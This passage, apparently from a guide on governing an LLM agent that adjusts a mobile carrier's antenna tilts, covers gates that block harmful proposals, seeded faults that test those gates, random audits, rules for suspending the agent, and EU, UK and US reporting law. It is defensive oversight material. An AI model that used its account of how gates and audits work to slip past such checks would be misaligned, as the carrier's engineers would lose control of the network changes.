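| Instructions, search ranking or many documents | Diagnosis and escalation | Rerun the regression suite | *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* |
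| | | Return to shadow mode if any safety result gets worse | Proposal |
| New tool, or wider limits on an old one | Blast radius and scope | Treat it as a new permission | Proposal |
| Gate software or rules | The gate's catch rate | Resend all seeded faults; require approval until the gate passes | Proposal |
| Network equipment software | Meaning of counters, effect of commands, rollback | Test all three in a laboratory, then require approval on that vendor's cells for two weeks | Proposal |
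| Cell added, moved or removed | The list of permitted cells | Take the neighbouring cells off the list until someone recalculates coverage | Proposal |
| New mix of faults | Overall success and harm rates | Recalculate the rates for the new mix; use shadow mode for new fault types | Proposal |
| No known change for a year | All of it, gradually | Test recent incidents, the gate and rollback before renewing | Proposal |

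The carrier needs an accurate record of what it approved. Bilal and colleagues note that an "agent card", a document listing an agent's obligations, doesn't enforce them. The gate can partly enforce them by comparing the approved versions with the running ones before each change and blocking the change if they differ.

### Measuring an agent at work

Harmful actions are the most important events to count, but they are too rare to give much warning. Near misses, which are harmful proposals that a gate stops, are more common. Suppose the gate stops 90% of harmful proposals and the cell agent normally has three near misses a quarter. It then causes about one harmful action every nine months. If its rate of harmful proposals triples, an alarm set at seven near misses a quarter has a 79% chance of going off that quarter, compared with 26% for an alarm set at two harmful actions. If the events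 are independent, both alarms have a false-alarm rate of about 3% to 4% a quarter.

Engineers have to review the gate's refusals to find the near misses, because the gate also refuses harmless proposals, such as one that arrives outside the change window. A fall in near misses could mean that the agent has improved or that the gate has stopped catching dangerous proposals. The carrier should keep sending seeded faults to the gate to check that it still refuses them.

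Overrides, where an engineer refuses, edits or reverses the agent's change, are similarly hard to interpret. Fewer overrides may mean that the agent has improved or that the engineers have stopped checking. Measuring the share of planted errors that the engineers catch can help to distinguish the two.

The carrier also needs results for each type of fault. The table compares two invented quarters with the same 1,800 changes of each kind.

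| Type of fault | Changes | Successful, first quarter | Successful, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal reaches too far | 1,400 | 1,358 (97%) | 1,372 (98%) |
| Crowded cell | 360 | 342 (95%) | 342 (95%) |
| Calls drop on trains | 40 | 36 (90%) | 24 (60%) |
| Total | 1,800 | 1,736 (96.4%) | 1,738 (96.6%) |

The average rises slightly even though the agent has become much worse at the train faults. With 40 cases, the fall is too large to be chance. A fault type with five cases a quarter would need offline tests as well. Checking many types also produces false alarms. With 20 types and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the carrier should expect one a quarter.

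### When engineers hide the agent's mistakes

Suppose the agent attributes dropped calls to an antenna's tilt when the real cause is a wet cable. It changes the tilt, and a technician who happens to be on site replaces the cable the next morning. Calls stop dropping, the ticket closes, and the software records the tilt change as successful.

This can inflate the agent's success rate. If 60 of 600 changes in a month follow a wrong diagnosis, and engineers fix the real cause of 45 of them before the software checks, the software will record 585 successes, or 97.5%, although the agent's diagnosis was right only 90% of the time. The agent's score would also rise if engineers corrected its mistakes faster.

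The errors can then spread through the ticket archive. The next time a cable gets wet, the agent may find dozens of old tickets in which a tilt change apparently solved the problem. To prevent this, the carrier should let the agent search only closed tickets whose cause an engineer has confirmed. The software should also record any human work on the cell or its neighbours in the following week, and treat the result as undecided until someone reviews it.

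A random audit of apparent successes catches some of the remaining mistakes. If reviewers examine 30 of the 585 each month, they have more than a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 45 mistakes. They would rarely find a harmful action, because those are much less common. The sample has to be random, since engineers who choose the cases will tend to pick ones that already look suspicious.

### Withdrawal rules

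The carrier should write its rules for withdrawing permission before the agent starts work, when nobody has a reason to excuse a particular failure. The rules below are again the author's proposals.

| Event | What stops | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful action, two rollbacks in a day, or the near-miss alarm | That action class | Software, at once |
| A clear fall in success on one type of fault | The agent's work on that type | The permission's owner, within a day |
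| A forbidden command reaches the network, a change is missing from the log, or the model's version is uncertain | All of the agent's write access | Software, at once |
| Signs that an outsider is steering the agent | All access, including reading | The security team |
| Anything else that worries the person running the shift | One class or the whole agent | That person, without asking anyone |

A harmful tilt change is mainly evidence about tilt changes, so the carrier need not suspend the agent's other work. A missing log entry is more serious than it looks because the carrier can no longer trust the record for any class of action. If the model itself caused the failure, the carrier should also suspend its other agents that use the same version of the model.

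To suspend the agent, the carrier revokes its credentials at the gate. It then hands open incidents to engineers, with the evidence gathered so far. Engineers should review the agent's recent changes but not automatically reverse them all, because a mass rollback is itself a large, untested change. The carrier should rehearse the procedure and time it.

Stopping the agent should be much easier than restarting it. One named person outside the team that builds the agent should decide when it may resume, because that team may have automation targets. A single harmful action that is within the budget and has no new cause may require only an investigation and a period in which people approve the agent's actions. If the team changes the agent to fix a fault, the changed agent needs new evidence.

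### Keeping the skill to work without it

A carrier can suspend its agent safely only if people can do the urgent work. Tilt tuning can usually wait a week, so suspending the cell agent would only be inconvenient. But if an agent restores failed services, the carrier needs enough trained people on every shift to take over.

Engineers lose practice quickly once an agent takes over. If ten engineers shared 7,300 tilt changes a year, each would make 730. If the agent took 95% of them, each engineer would make about 37. These would probably be the hardest ones, so a new engineer would have few easy cases to learn from. Switching the agent off for one week in eight would give each engineer about 90 more changes a year. The carrier could also have engineers diagnose some incidents before they see the agent's answer.

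Drills can show whether this is enough. In an emulated network, the team works without the agent on an unfamiliar fault, and the carrier compares the team's speed and errors with results from before the agent was introduced. If the team has become much slower at urgent repairs, the carrier should reduce the agent's share of that work, even if the agent is doing well.

### From a near miss to a restored permission

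In this invented case, the cell agent makes up to 20 changes a night on all 400 permitted cells. On 1 March, a vendor updates the software on its base stations. At 1:40 a.m. on 3 March, the gate blocks a tilt change that would have left a street without signal. The neighbouring cell, which should have covered the street, is in sleep mode to save power.

The engineer on duty records a near miss and finds that, since the update, the agent's status tool has listed sleeping cells as active instead of off. The engineer suspends changes near that vendor's cells. The update should have led to laboratory tests, but nobody had told the permission's owner about it.

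Later that morning, engineers review the agent's 31 changes since the update. One had left a car park without signal from 3 a.m. to 5 a.m. on 2 March. The gate had approved it because the neighbouring cell was still switched on at the time. The software had counted the change as a success because dropped calls fell to zero, but they fell only because nobody in the car park could make a call. Losing the last signal breaks an invariant, so this was a harmful action. The carrier therefore suspends all tilt changes.

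The team corrects the status tool. It also changes the gate to calculate coverage as if every neighbour that might sleep that night were off. By 20 March, the agent has passed the offline suite, including 12 new cases involving sleeping cells. The gate has stopped all 44 earlier seeded faults and ten new ones.

Because the agent's tool has changed, its count of clean proposals starts again. It makes 350 proposals in shadow mode over 18 nights and another 260 with an engineer's approval over 13 nights, all clean. From 20 April it acts alone on 150 cells for eight weeks, and on 15 June it returns to all 400. Taking 15 weeks is reasonable even though the mistake only left a car park without signal for two hours, because the same mistake could have affected a larger area and engineers can do the tuning in the meantime.

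### What the law requires in late 2026

In the US, the FCC's *Disruptions to Communications* (2004), as amended to August 2026, sets the rules for reporting outages. A wireless carrier must notify the FCC within 120 minutes of discovering an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes. The same deadline applies if a mobile switching centre, which connects calls, fails for 30 minutes. An initial report is due within 72 hours of discovery and a final one within 30 days. Failures of the 911 emergency service have separate criteria. In 2024 the FCC also required wireless carriers to report to a separate disaster system.

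A bad antenna tilt that affects 2,000 customers for ten minutes is far below the outage reporting threshold. The same mistake on 15 such cells for 30 minutes would reach it. Outage reports are presumed confidential, so other carriers can't normally learn from them.

In the UK, the *Communications Act 2003* defines a "security compromise" to include anything that compromises a network's availability or performance, so an agent's mistake can qualify without any attacker. Carriers must take appropriate and proportionate measures to identify, reduce and prepare for such risks, and must prevent or remedy the harm when a compromise occurs. Under a section added by the *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021*, they must also report certain compromises to Ofcom, the regulator, as soon as reasonably practicable. Ofcom's *Draft revised General statement of policy* describes the regulator's powers to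 inspect networks, order interim measures and impose fines. A government code of practice gives more detailed guidance to carriers with relevant turnover of at least £50 million, and Ofcom can require a carrier to explain why it hasn't followed the code.

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022, which each country applies through its national law, covers security measures and incident reporting. A carrier must give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.

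Under the EU's AI Act, a network agent is high-risk if it is a "safety component" of critical digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interpret this term narrowly. The system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and a member state must have designated the operator as a critical entity. A fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre qualifies, but systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise the network or predict its load don't. On this reading, the cell agent isn't high-risk.

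The law changed two months later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation and automation. But a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that this rule can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety. An agent that can cut off emergency calls might be one of them. The Commission's road-traffic examples also suggest that the power to act matters, since they include software that adjusts traffic lights but not software that only analyses traffic.

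The cell agent probably still falls outside the high-risk category, because it optimises radio coverage and acts only where neighbouring cells overlap. The classification of an agent that reroutes emergency calls is much less clear. Under the draft guidelines, adding human approval doesn't by itself make a system low-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

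If an agent falls into this category, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027. They apply to an agent in service before then only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. A carrier should ask its lawyers whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

The table separates these duties from the advice in earlier parts of this section.

| Matter | Legal duty | Good practice |
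|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Report outages or incidents that meet the national criteria | Record every harmful action and near miss, however small |
| Preventing harm | In the UK and EU, take appropriate and proportionate security measures | Use gates, staged release and withdrawal rules |
| Changing the model | Check whether it affects the agent's status under the AI Act | Suspend the new version until it passes a shadow trial |
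| Human oversight | Required for high-risk systems in the EU from December 2027 | Set it for each action class, and keep people able to take over |
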